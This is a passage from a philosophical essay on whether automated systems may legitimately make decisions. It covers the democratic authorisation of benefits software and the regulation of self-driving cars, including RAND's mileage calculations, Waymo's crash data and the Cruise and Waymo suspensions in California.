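The most detailed attempt to choose them is the "non-delegable core". Engin and Hand (2025), in *The Non-Delegable Core*, use the term for governing functions that must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, not because AI lacks the ability. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, develop the idea. They hold that a decision belongs to the core if it involves

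- fundamental rights,
- coercive power,
- irreversible consequences, or
- moral judgement about circumstances that nobody could fully specify in advance.

A person has to take part in making these decisions. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards is not enough. Others must be able to sanction, remove or overrule whoever bears the responsibility, and the authority to decide must be traceable to the public. Having one AI system check another doesn't help, because it lengthens the chain of authority without ending it in a person.

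Engin and colleagues also describe an "accountability-capability paradox", in which people become less able to second-guess a system, and more tempted to defer to it, as its performance improves. They regard such deference as delegation in effect, so they think better performance makes it more urgent to settle in advance which decisions people must keep.

To see how the criteria work, suppose two households ask the benefits office for help with rent and the formula refuses both. One is making a routine monthly reapplication and has some savings. The other will be evicted within two weeks.

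| Criterion | Household with savings | Household facing eviction |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Doubtful, since the office could repay a mistake next month | Probably, since a late payment wouldn't bring back the home |
| Coercive power | No | Not by the office, though a court may enforce the eviction |
| Irreversible consequences | No | Yes |
| Moral judgement that nobody could specify in advance | No, if the formula settles the matter | Yes, if the office may make exceptions |

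The entries on rights follow Engin and colleagues, who count only rights whose violation nobody can adequately remedy later. Meeting one criterion is enough, so a caseworker must decide the second claim. The first may fall outside the core, although Engin and colleagues list a single welfare determination among their typical examples. The program may not be able to tell the households apart, because it sees their income and expenses but not the letter from the landlord. In that case, a person would have to look at every claim to find out which ones a caseworker must decide. The office could avoid this by letting the program grant claims and sending every refusal to a caseworker.

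The core can also include patterns of decisions. Engin and colleagues think that millions of small decisions, such as which posts a platform removes, can together have an effect that people must not leave to machines. In those cases, they ask for an institution that continuously monitors the pattern and can correct it, rather than a person behind every decision.

Someone might object that people have already made all these decisions, because people wrote the rules and the program only carries them out. Robert Sparrow's respect-based argument against autonomous weapons faces the same difficulty. In *Robots and respect* he admits that its strongest form works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which a commander kills, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Engin and colleagues reply to the objection that rules can't settle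 decisions in the core in advance, so writing the rules isn't the same as making the decision. That reply fits their criterion about moral judgement but not the others. For example, Parliament could fix a prison term for an offence down to the day, which would leave nothing to judgement but still be coercive.

The boundary of the core is also vague. Engin and colleagues leave the details to later work in each field, and Susienka leaves them to public debate. A vague boundary can still be workable, since parliaments set a voting age even though nobody can say on which day a teenager becomes fit to vote. The greater danger is that the organisations running the software will draw the line wherever it suits them and move it as the software improves. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) notes that it is unclear which consequential decisions even the leading AI developers commit to reserving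 for people.

### Indifferent officials and wrongful refusals

Many officials don't bear the moral weight of their decisions either. A caseworker with sixty files to clear in a morning may refuse a family without giving it a thought. The argument about soldiers' reasons has the same problem. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that a weapon that can't act for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, two of whom helped make the original argument, now accept that it "cuts both ways". They concede that if most soldiers kill from evil motives, a concern about acting for the wrong reasons would favour replacing them with machines.

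Tasioulas answers that we can at least hope for understanding from a human judge, whereas it makes no sense to hope for it from an AI system. Susienka thinks that if an official feels nothing when making a life-changing decision about someone, the fault is the official's. Both may be right, but a caseworker's capacity for respect does little for a claimant if the caseworker doesn't use it. If Susienka is right about what the office owes claimants, it must keep its caseworkers and also give them time to read the files.

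Reserving a decision for people also does harm if a machine would decide better, as the system did in the earlier example. Anyone who loses her rent money because the office kept its caseworkers has a complaint of her own, which doesn't depend on adding up other people's losses. In a similar spirit, *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, 2015) defends autonomous weapons without relying on the total number of lives saved. It takes the same non-aggregative approach to right and wrong as just war theory.

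Susienka concedes that an AI decision may sometimes be the best option overall, provided that people are honest about what they are giving up. Purves and colleagues likewise allow that far fewer mistakes could justify using an autonomous weapon. They all treat the missing respect or missing reasons as a serious objection that good enough performance can outweigh. Engin and colleagues are stricter and rule out delegating decisions in the core, however capable the system is. Yet they also hold that a state fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives. These two claims are compatible if caseworkers who decide with the system's help do at least as well as the system alone, as they did in the earlier example. If they did worse, some people would lose their aid because of the rule against delegation, and Engin and colleagues would have to justify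 that loss to them.

### Is this a claim about capability after all?

Susienka argues that machines can't bear moral weight because they lack self-consciousness and emotion and don't share human vulnerability. These are claims about what machines are like, so they might not hold for a different kind of machine. Skerker and colleagues now argue that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to agents who can reason morally and understand the value of human life, and they say explicitly that such agents need not be human. In their view, artificial agents fail this condition because they have no projects of their own and no sense of their own mortality, so a machine that had both might meet it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots will have to respond appropriately to blame, which might be a small step toward such a machine.

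So the claim is partly about a capability that accuracy tests don't measure. A program could stop making wrongful refusals altogether without becoming conscious. The decision would still be reserved for people however well machines made it, though perhaps not if machines became conscious.

Susienka adds that even a machine able to bear moral weight would lack the obligations that people have to one another. But a caseworker acquires many of her duties to claimants by taking the job, and it isn't obvious why a conscious machine couldn't do the same.

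Engin and colleagues read Weizenbaum as relying on computers' lack of compassion and wisdom. They try to avoid that issue by resting their own case on who can answer to the public for a decision. Unlike a program, a minister can lose her job over a bad decision. But they accept that an institution can bear responsibility, and a city could answer for its software much as it answers for its buses. They would reply that a person must still be present when the decision is made, because authorisation is "structurally a human relationship". Whether that is true depends on how anyone gains authority over others.

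## The case that permission depends on authorisation

Some philosophers think permission to decide depends on a chain of authorisation, in which everyone who holds power over others received it from someone entitled to give it. A caseworker in Trelleborg, for example, may refuse a claim because a city committee gave her that power. The committee got it from a statute, and voters elected the parliament that passed the statute. On this view, a program that outperforms the caseworker still needs a place in the chain. Without one, it has no more right to settle claims than a kind retired judge who started doing so without authorisation.

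### Being right and being in charge

Doctors usually know better than their patients which treatment would work, but as the philosopher David Estlund (2007) points out in *Democratic Authority*, their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people never consented to their government, so in politics it is tempting to treat expertise as a substitute for consent. Estlund calls the step from "she knows best" to "she may rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people are better than others at making political decisions, but denies that this settles who should make them.

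Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose one religion is true, and its followers therefore know best how everyone should live. If knowing best gave people a right to rule, these followers would have a right to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that the followers know best. Estlund thinks a claim to rule needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. He sets aside objections from people who are vicious, for example, or who believe that their own race should govern the rest.

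The example doesn't carry over perfectly to software. Doubts about a religion can stay reasonable forever, whereas the benefits office can address doubts about its software by publishing its test and letting anyone repeat it. Disagreement about what the test should have measured is harder to remove. A claimant might accept every figure and still think the test should have counted the loss of conversation with a caseworker.

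### What, how and who

In his Tanner lecture, Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, asks three questions about any power that some people hold over others: what they use it for, how they use it, and who they are to have it. At the benefits office, the "what" is getting money to people who qualify. The "how" includes publishing the rules, treating like cases alike and letting people appeal. The "who" is whether the people running the office have a right to that power. (Lazar calls this right "authority" and keeps "legitimacy" for the "how". Most other writers use "legitimacy" for the right itself.)

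Lazar argues that a body can make good decisions through good procedures and still lack the authority to govern. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, whose decisions he finds mostly reasonable and its procedures impeccable. The board has its power only because the company decided to create it, so in his view it has no authority to govern. He makes a similar complaint about companies that train AI models to follow human values, because he thinks this training at best improves what the models do.

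Lazar thinks it matters who holds power because power over other people is always somewhat objectionable. It exposes them to interference, places them below someone else, and leaves them less able to govern themselves. Good results can outweigh these objections but don't remove them. The objections mostly go away if the community grants the power through democratic procedures and can take it back.

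Susienka thinks that a correct decision by a machine can wrong the person it concerns. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar suggests instead that someone who receives a correct decision from an unauthorised decision-maker often has no valid complaint of her own, but the rest of the community does, because it had a right to choose who holds power. On this view, if the program that appeared overnight had decided every claim correctly, the city's voters would have more to object to than the claimants.

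Lazar also argues that authorisation has to be public. He imagines a town that uses a secret computer system to pick 100 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some litter and can't prove that she is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

### Two confusions about legitimacy

Stone and Mittelstadt think that most writers on automated decisions have neglected the "who" question because they mistake other things for legitimacy.

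One of these is public acceptance. The sociologist Max Weber held that every system of authority rests on people's belief in it, and many social scientists since then have called an institution legitimate to the extent that people think it is. Stone and Mittelstadt find the same tendency among researchers who study technology, citing danah boyd, who traces the legitimacy of data to a shared belief that the data are sound, and Waldman and Martin, who want more research on when people see algorithmic policy decisions as legitimate. They admit that it's often unclear whether such writers confuse this belief with an entitlement to authority or are only studying the belief. They object that someone who calls police use of facial recognition illegitimate is not making a claim about public opinion.

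Beliefs about legitimacy can also be wrong. The public thought well of Enron until its misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more such mistakes with automated systems, because people stop questioning services they use every day, software looks objective, and companies often keep its workings secret. They still think public opinion is useful, since companies that depend on public approval may change their behaviour to keep it.

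The other mistake is to confuse legitimacy with fairness, accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Calo and Citron, for example, argue that software is undermining the legitimacy of American agencies, because legislatures give agencies power for their expertise and efficiency, and officials who run error-prone software they don't understand seem to have neither. Waldman, in an earlier article of his own, makes fairness a key requirement of legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that these qualities concern how people use a power or what they use it for, so better software could supply all of them and still leave the power with someone who had no right to it.

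Proponents of this view compare an AI system that makes decisions without authorisation to a person who takes over a friend's finances. Even if your friend is bad with money, and you have an excellent record as an investor and want only the best for her, you are not entitled to take over her bank account without her permission.

Even so, they don't think it is always impermissible to use illegitimate power. South Africa's apartheid government had no right to rule, yet it was right to enforce the law against murder. By the same reasoning, a city whose caseworkers all fell ill might be justified in letting an unauthorised program pay the rent of people who would otherwise lose their homes. The city would still owe its residents a proper decision about the program afterwards.

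### Where the authority could come from

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three possible sources of authority and expect different ones to suit different systems.

Consent must be informed and voluntary. People often don't know that an automated system is judging them, and few could follow an explanation of how it works. Many also have no alternative. A defendant can't pick a court that doesn't use risk scores, and a borrower can't avoid credit scoring if every lender relies on it. Poor people have the fewest alternatives, so if legitimacy required consent, they would face illegitimate systems most often. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems.

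The philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason requires justifications in terms that all reasonable citizens share, rather than ones that rely on a particular religion or moral outlook. Reuben Binns has proposed applying it to algorithmic decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt object that Rawls intended it for constitutional essentials, on which reasonable people can largely agree. Reasonable people can't be expected to agree on how many people a court should wrongly detain to prevent one crime. The benefits office has the same problem with its weights of 5 and 1, because no shared principle establishes that a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful grant rather than three times. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure and for groups whose members already think alike, such as some professions.

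Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives people equal influence over who holds power and so works even when they continue to disagree. One objection is that voters know nothing about designing software. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that Parliament licenses insurers, sets their capital requirements and forbids them to discriminate, but doesn't calculate anyone's premium. It could authorise automated systems in the same way and leave the technical choices to experts. Real democracies fall well short of equal influence, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that this weakens the authority those democracies confer.

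Stone and Mittelstadt's verdicts are somewhat gentler in the version of the paper they published in a journal in 2025. They say that consent and public reason can make some automated systems legitimate, despite serious difficulties, but that democratic authorisation is more promising and applies more widely.

The insurance example doesn't settle which choices are technical. The cutoff at the benefits office determines how many eligible people go without money so that the city can avoid paying others by mistake, even though it looks like a software setting. If parliament authorises the program but the company that sells it picks the cutoff, the company has set policy without being elected to do so.

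### Legitimacy before fairness

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), describes how programmers can accidentally take over some of the power to make policy. Offices often ask them to turn written rules into code, and where the rules are vague, they have to choose an interpretation. An accuracy test wouldn't reveal this shift in power if the people who ran it treated the programmers' interpretation as correct.

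The chapter's main claim is that people should ask whether to use an automated system at all before they ask whether it treats groups equally. Making facial analysis software equally accurate for every race does nothing for people who fear that governments will use it to oppress them. Barocas and colleagues add that companies can equalise results between groups fairly easily, without answering any objection to the system's existence.

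In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) develops the point with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if the journalists had found no gap. Some people would still object to detaining anyone for a crime they haven't committed yet.

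However, "legitimacy" in the chapter covers much more than authorisation, including whether a system's predictions have any sound basis. Barocas and colleagues say that limits on accuracy can undermine it. They also say that companies need legitimacy because people will otherwise resist them, which is a point about what people believe. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that legitimacy comes before fairness, but criticise Barocas and colleagues for making legitimacy depend on accurate predictions and acceptable goals, because these don't show who is entitled to the power.

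### What government agencies can teach

Caputo thinks the law governing American agencies could help people decide which parts of AI governance to hand over to AI systems, since agencies too can have aims of their own. He draws on both the limits on what Congress may delegate and the procedures agencies must follow.

Judges who can't assess an agency's science can still check whether it considered the evidence and gave its real reasons, not ones thought up afterwards. Agencies must also announce most new rules in advance and respond to public comments. Caputo proposes similar requirements for AI systems. He thinks tools for examining a model's internal workings might eventually confirm its reasons more reliably than anyone can confirm an official's.

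For example, an AI company has to decide how capable a model must be before it gets a full safety evaluation. Caputo suggests that an AI system could research and propose a threshold under clear instructions, while an accountable person might keep the power to accept or reject it. He is more willing to let AI systems decide how to divide the company's safety testers' time, with a person approving any very large shift.

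Caputo presents all this as a preliminary sketch, and the comparison has an important flaw. Congress can give agencies power over the public because voters gave power to Congress. An AI company never had authority over the public, so it can't pass any on to its model, however good its instructions are.

Agencies are also made up of people who argue with each other and sometimes refuse to cooperate. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) holds that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. A caseworker whose boss told her to reject every applicant from one neighbourhood might complain, leak the order or quietly ignore it. An office that replaced her with software that carried out every order would need some other safeguard.

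### Does software change who holds power?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, rejects calls for broader public participation in decisions about AI, partly because he thinks they aren't grounded in any demand for legitimation. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he reasons that organisations use AI within systems that are already coercive, and that AI doesn't make the coercion more pervasive. The city could refuse claims before it had any software, and if it held that power legitimately then, it is hard to see why installing a program should change that.

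Stone and Mittelstadt reply that new authorisation is necessary whenever a new party gains power or an existing power changes, regardless of the amount of coercion. When courts adopted COMPAS, its developer, Northpointe, gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Lazar adds that Northpointe's chief executive could affect bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. Previously, nobody could have done that without going through legislatures or courts.

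This is convincing about Northpointe, but it would require too much as a general rule. The committee gains a new decision-maker whenever it hires a caseworker, yet it doesn't need a new statute each time because existing law lets it delegate to employees. A change needs new authorisation only if the original grant of power doesn't cover it. In Trelleborg the old law didn't cover the program, so parliament had to act. Stone and Mittelstadt seem to accept this, since they say that many lenders and employers who use automated systems may already have all the authority they need. They also agree with Himmelreich that existing legislatures and regulators should handle authorisation.

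### Standards made for human rulers

A more radical doubt is whether standards of legitimacy apply to algorithms at all. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* argues that public decision-making by algorithm threatens political legitimacy because people can't see how the algorithms reach their decisions. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of what rulers owe the public. Algorithms don't seem to be bound by such obligations in the same way. A program whose reasons are obscure isn't concealing them, so it doesn't wrong people as an official who conceals her reasons does.

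Volkov concludes only that opponents of rule by algorithm need new arguments, not that such rule would be legitimate. Sean Donahue offers one in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*. He agrees that the usual objections to rule by experts may not apply to AI, but he thinks rule by AI would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together. Presumably citizens would have less to be proud of if an AI system had abolished poverty in their country than if they had voted to do it themselves.

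Volkov's point is weaker for today's systems. The people who design and run them have obligations, and Lazar and Stone and Mittelstadt want someone to authorise the power of those people.

Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automation can serve freedom and equality better than officials do. They start from the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree whenever they depend on someone else's uncontrolled will, even a kind person's. A police officer who may search anyone she reasonably suspects has a good deal of this power. Because a program has no will, it can't dominate anyone and nobody has to flatter it.

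A program may carry out the will of whoever installed it, as Sparks and Jayaram concede about a bank that automates its loan decisions to suit itself. They think automation reduces domination only if elected representatives or their appointees adopt the program, people can contest its decisions, and it gives weight only to factors that everyone can accept. Their case for replacing officials with software therefore requires authorisation too.

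### Can anyone authorise an incompetent decision-maker?

Suppose parliament voted, after a full debate, to let the benefits office decide claims by tossing a coin. Every citizen would have had an equal say, but people whose claims were refused would still have a serious complaint.

Estlund argues that if democracy were valuable only because it is fair, countries could replace elections with coin tosses, which also treat everyone equally because no one has any influence over the result. People want a vote because they expect voters to do at least somewhat better than chance. Estlund compares democracy with trial by jury. A jailer may not release a prisoner just because he thinks the jury got it wrong, but the verdict binds him only because juries tend to get it right.

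This also helps Estlund answer the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". Estlund needn't defend the second answer, because he thinks a procedure has authority if it does better than chance and is the most reliable of those that reasonable people could all accept.

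So power may require some competence even if expertise alone doesn't justify it. The philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Caplan quotes in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, uses this distinction to argue that uninformed and irrational voters shouldn't be allowed to vote. One can reject that conclusion and still think that a program with a terrible error rate shouldn't decide claims, whoever approved it.

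Calo and Citron's argument looks stronger in this light. If a legislature gave an agency power because of its expertise, an agency that can't understand its own software may have lost the basis for that power. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a grant of power can come with conditions, and that it is illegitimate to use the power while breaching them. Lazar's comparison with consent supports the same conclusion, because he doubts that uninformed authorisation counts for much. A parliament that approved a program because of a misleading accuracy figure would be like a patient who agreed to an operation after the surgeon lied about his record.

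The condition matters most when decisions also affect people who didn't authorise the decision-maker. You may let an incompetent friend manage your own savings, but Parliament grants power over everyone, including people who voted against it.

It is less clear how competent a system has to be. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 claimants at the benefits office qualify for aid. Tossing a coin would produce about 3,000 wrongful denials and 2,000 wrongful grants, for a loss of 3,000 × 5 + 2,000 × 1 = 17,000, compared with 1,700 for the caseworkers and 1,000 for the system. A program that made five times as many errors of each kind as the caseworkers would have a loss of 8,500, half the coin's, but few people would want it deciding claims. A more plausible minimum than beating chance is that a system shouldn't do much worse than the people it replaces.

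Wherever the minimum lies, exceeding it by a wide margin does not give a system the right to decide. Parliament could still choose the caseworkers over the system, though it would owe an explanation to the people who lost aid as a result. Setting the minimum also requires judging how much harm is tolerable. If permission depends on authorisation, parliament or the committees should make that judgement, not the company that sells the program.

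## Self-driving cars

Companies and regulators usually express the harm they will tolerate from self-driving cars as a crash rate, which they compare with the rate for human drivers. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, which Monash University (2018) submitted to an Australian government consultation, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard describe where this comparison comes from. Every engineer they had heard speak on the subject began with a statistic about road deaths, of which there are about 1.25 million a year worldwide. Another common statistic is that human error causes more than 90% of crashes. People who argue from these figures that machines can drive better and will save lives are already treating the question of whether a machine may drive as dependent on how well it can drive.

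### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016 nobody could show that self-driving cars were safer than human drivers. Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles, far too few to compare their rates of death and injury with people's. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough.

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving, so the chance of a death in any one mile was *F* = 0.0000000109. Suppose a self-driving fleet were exactly that dangerous. Its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *F*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the cars are no more dangerous than people, *n* has to be large enough for this chance to fall to 5%:

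(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F* ≈ 275 million miles.

The 3 appears because ln(0.05) is very close to −3 and ln(1 − *F*) is very close to −*F*. Human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, and a fleet just as dangerous would have a one in twenty chance of covering it without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

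A fleet fails that test after a single death, and showing that it is safer than human drivers then takes far more driving. If its true death rate were 20% below the human one, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it. Injuries are much more common, so proving a 20% lower injury rate with the same chance of success would take 161 million miles.

Waymo, which began as Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the first calculation. But in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That death counts in the calculation, even though nobody would blame the Waymo for it.

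The injury figures are more informative. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, roughly 180 instead of 1,020. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were 95% less frequent, about 3 instead of 58. Waymo chose the method, but it used crash reports that it has to file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

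An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The size of the advantage depends a lot on the method. In San Francisco the institute found only 35% fewer crashes, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result anywhere. Both analyses are still strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than people on city streets.

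### Releasing cars early and banning drivers

Long before such evidence existed, many people argued that regulators shouldn't wait for it. Mark Rosekind, then the top American road safety official, said in 2016 that "if we wait for perfect, we'll be waiting for a very, very long time". RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents a study by Kalra and David Groves as an answer to his question about how many lives would be lost by waiting.

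RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared two policies across hundreds of possible futures. One allowed self-driving cars onto the market once they were 10% safer than the average driver, and the other only once they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting for the safer cars saved no lives in any of these futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

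The 10% improvement in safety accounts for only part of this. About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads, so making every car 10% safer overnight would have saved some 3,500 lives a year, or about 105,000 over three decades. The largest savings depend on the cars continuing to improve, and improving sooner because they are already on the road.

RAND's two reports are also hard to apply together. The formula in *Driving to Safety* implies that proving a 10% improvement in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, so no regulator could know before deployment that a car had met the lower standard. Somebody would have to expose the public to the car on incomplete evidence. *The Enemy of Good* gives a strong reason to do so, but doesn't show who should decide. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers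 would share liability, with rules that regulators could revise as they learned more.

Sparrow and Howard draw a more radical conclusion from the life-saving argument. They accept that people may risk their own lives, but argue that people have a much weaker right to endanger others who haven't agreed to it, which helps explain why the public supports laws against drunk driving. Once a car would be safer driving itself, anyone who takes the wheel puts pedestrians and other road users in extra danger. In their view, she becomes the moral equivalent of a drunk robot, and the law should eventually stop her from driving. They imagine that the courts might act first, when someone injured by a human driver sues her for not letting the car drive.

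She could reply that the law already lets people impose avoidable risks on each other. Lower speed limits and devices that prevent speeding would also save lives, but most governments require neither. Sparrow and Howard answer that drivers resent speed limiters because they take something away, while self-driving technology frees people from a chore. That difference may explain why a ban on human driving would be more popular than a ban on speeding, but it doesn't show that either ban is right.

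A self-driving car could be safer than the average driver but less safe than most drivers, because a small number of young or reckless people cause most fatal crashes. A careful driver might be worse off in such a car, and making her use it would risk her life for other people's benefit. Sparrow and Howard think that followers of Kant, who object to using one person for the sake of others, might therefore want to wait until the cars are safer than even the best drivers. Sparrow and Howard themselves think governments should base the decision on the number of lives saved, and they expect the cars to overtake the best drivers soon after the average ones.

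If this argument is sound, humans should not be permitted to drive. It would not follow that Waymo should be permitted to operate its cars, because a city could also reduce the number of dangerous drivers by building trams.

### Who agreed to the risk, and who shares it out

A robotaxi's passengers have agreed to ride in it, but pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk it poses to them. They haven't individually agreed to the risks of human drivers either. Legislatures accept those risks on everyone's behalf and decide who gets a licence. So if Stone and Mittelstadt are right that individual consent can legitimize only low-stakes systems, the question about robotaxis is which public body may accept the risk on behalf of pedestrians.

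A falling crash rate can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 70 people in cars and 30 on foot, and self-driving cars would kill 20 in cars and 40 on foot. Total deaths would fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by a third. Waymo's record shows no such increase (its rate of crashes that injure pedestrians is 93% lower than that of human drivers), but a regulator who looked only at total deaths wouldn't notice if another company's cars killed more pedestrians than human drivers do.

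For several years, the best-known way to discuss who should bear the risk was the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone has to choose whom a runaway vehicle kills. Edmond Awad and colleagues turned it into a website, the Moral Machine, and reported the results in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors chose between two outcomes for a self-driving car that could no longer stop. The victims, some of them dogs or cats, differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and in whether they were passengers or pedestrians and were crossing legally.

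The site collected almost 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. People strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and people in countries with more economic inequality were more willing to save a person of high status.

Germany's transport ministry had already asked an ethics commission, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, to propose rules for such cars. In its 2017 report, the commission ruled out software that chooses between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, so under its rules a car may not favour the young even if most people would like it to. The commission allowed programming that reduces the number of injuries in general, but said that those who create the risk must not sacrifice uninvolved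 people. In 2021 the German parliament wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into its law on autonomous driving.

The commission also considered the questions that Sparrow and Howard raise. It wanted self-driving systems to need a license from public authorities, granted only if the systems promised less harm than human drivers. It thought there might even be a moral duty to introduce them. But it considered a legal obligation to use them ethically questionable, because such an obligation could reduce people to parts of a network.

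Trolley cases did make it clearer that engineers can set a car's priorities months before an emergency, for thousands of cars at once, whereas a human driver swerves by instinct. As Sparrow and Howard put it, cars that run the same software effectively have the same driver.

But the cases also drew attention away from how cars distribute risk in ordinary driving. An article in Stuff reports that engineers consider stopping the safest response to any emergency, and it criticizes philosophers preoccupied with the trolley problem for overlooking broader issues. A car's software affects far more people through how much room it leaves a cyclist, or how fast it passes a parked van that might hide a child, than through such dilemmas. Sparrow and Howard add that protecting vulnerable road users may mean treating them differently from others, sometimes to the passengers' disadvantage.

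The Moral Machine also didn't address who should make these choices, because it gave every visitor the power to decide. Its results are useful evidence of what people prefer, though the visitors were volunteers and disproportionately young men. But the results can't authorise a carmaker to do anything. Germany's rule has a better claim to authority, whatever one thinks of its content, because a parliament adopted it.

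### Two suspensions in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has twice taken away a leading robotaxi company's permission to operate, for quite different reasons.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met with Cruise the next day and left without knowing about the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

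Cruise said it had shown the officials the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to, but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. It also concluded that the staff had relied on the video instead of explaining what happened. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal investigators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a month later.

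The car clearly performed badly, and that might have been enough for a suspension. But the company's lack of candour was a separate reason for suspension, which better software wouldn't have addressed. A regulator gets most of its evidence about a fleet from the company that runs it. If the company withholds what happened in the worst twenty feet of a crash, officials have reason to doubt the rest of its evidence. The case is also a problem for anyone who relies on *The Enemy of Good*, because releasing cars early saves many lives only if they stay on the road and keep improving.

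Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reports that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after several of its cars drove into sections closed for construction, and began bringing the rides back in late July. On 5 November, three more cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

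On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every state but still provided more than half a million rides a week on other streets (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The company pointed out that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Its cars were still off the freeways at the end of the month (Planetizen, *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?*, 2026).

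A ban on self-driving cars may be reasonable even if they have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, so the figure doesn't show how well the cars drive there. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so miles driven a year or two ago may be a poor guide to today's cars. A regulator also doesn't need to wait for a car to hit a road worker before deciding that it can't recognise a closed road.

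The freeway ban was about performance. The DMV will lift it once Waymo shows that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In its published reasons, the DMV doesn't accuse the company of hiding anything. The highway patrol incident does involve authority in one sense, since the police are entitled to control traffic and the car didn't defer to them. But obeying the police is part of driving well, so better software would solve this problem too.

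The DMV had given both companies their permits under state law, and it used the same legal power to restrict them. It did not question in either case whether machines should drive at all. Many people in San Francisco thought the state shouldn't have had the only say.

### Jobs and control of the streets

In August 2023, two months before the Cruise crash, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. City officials had objected, including the fire department, which complained that robotaxis had repeatedly got in the way of its crews. Some residents had been disabling the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The city could not refuse the permits because California gives that power to state agencies.

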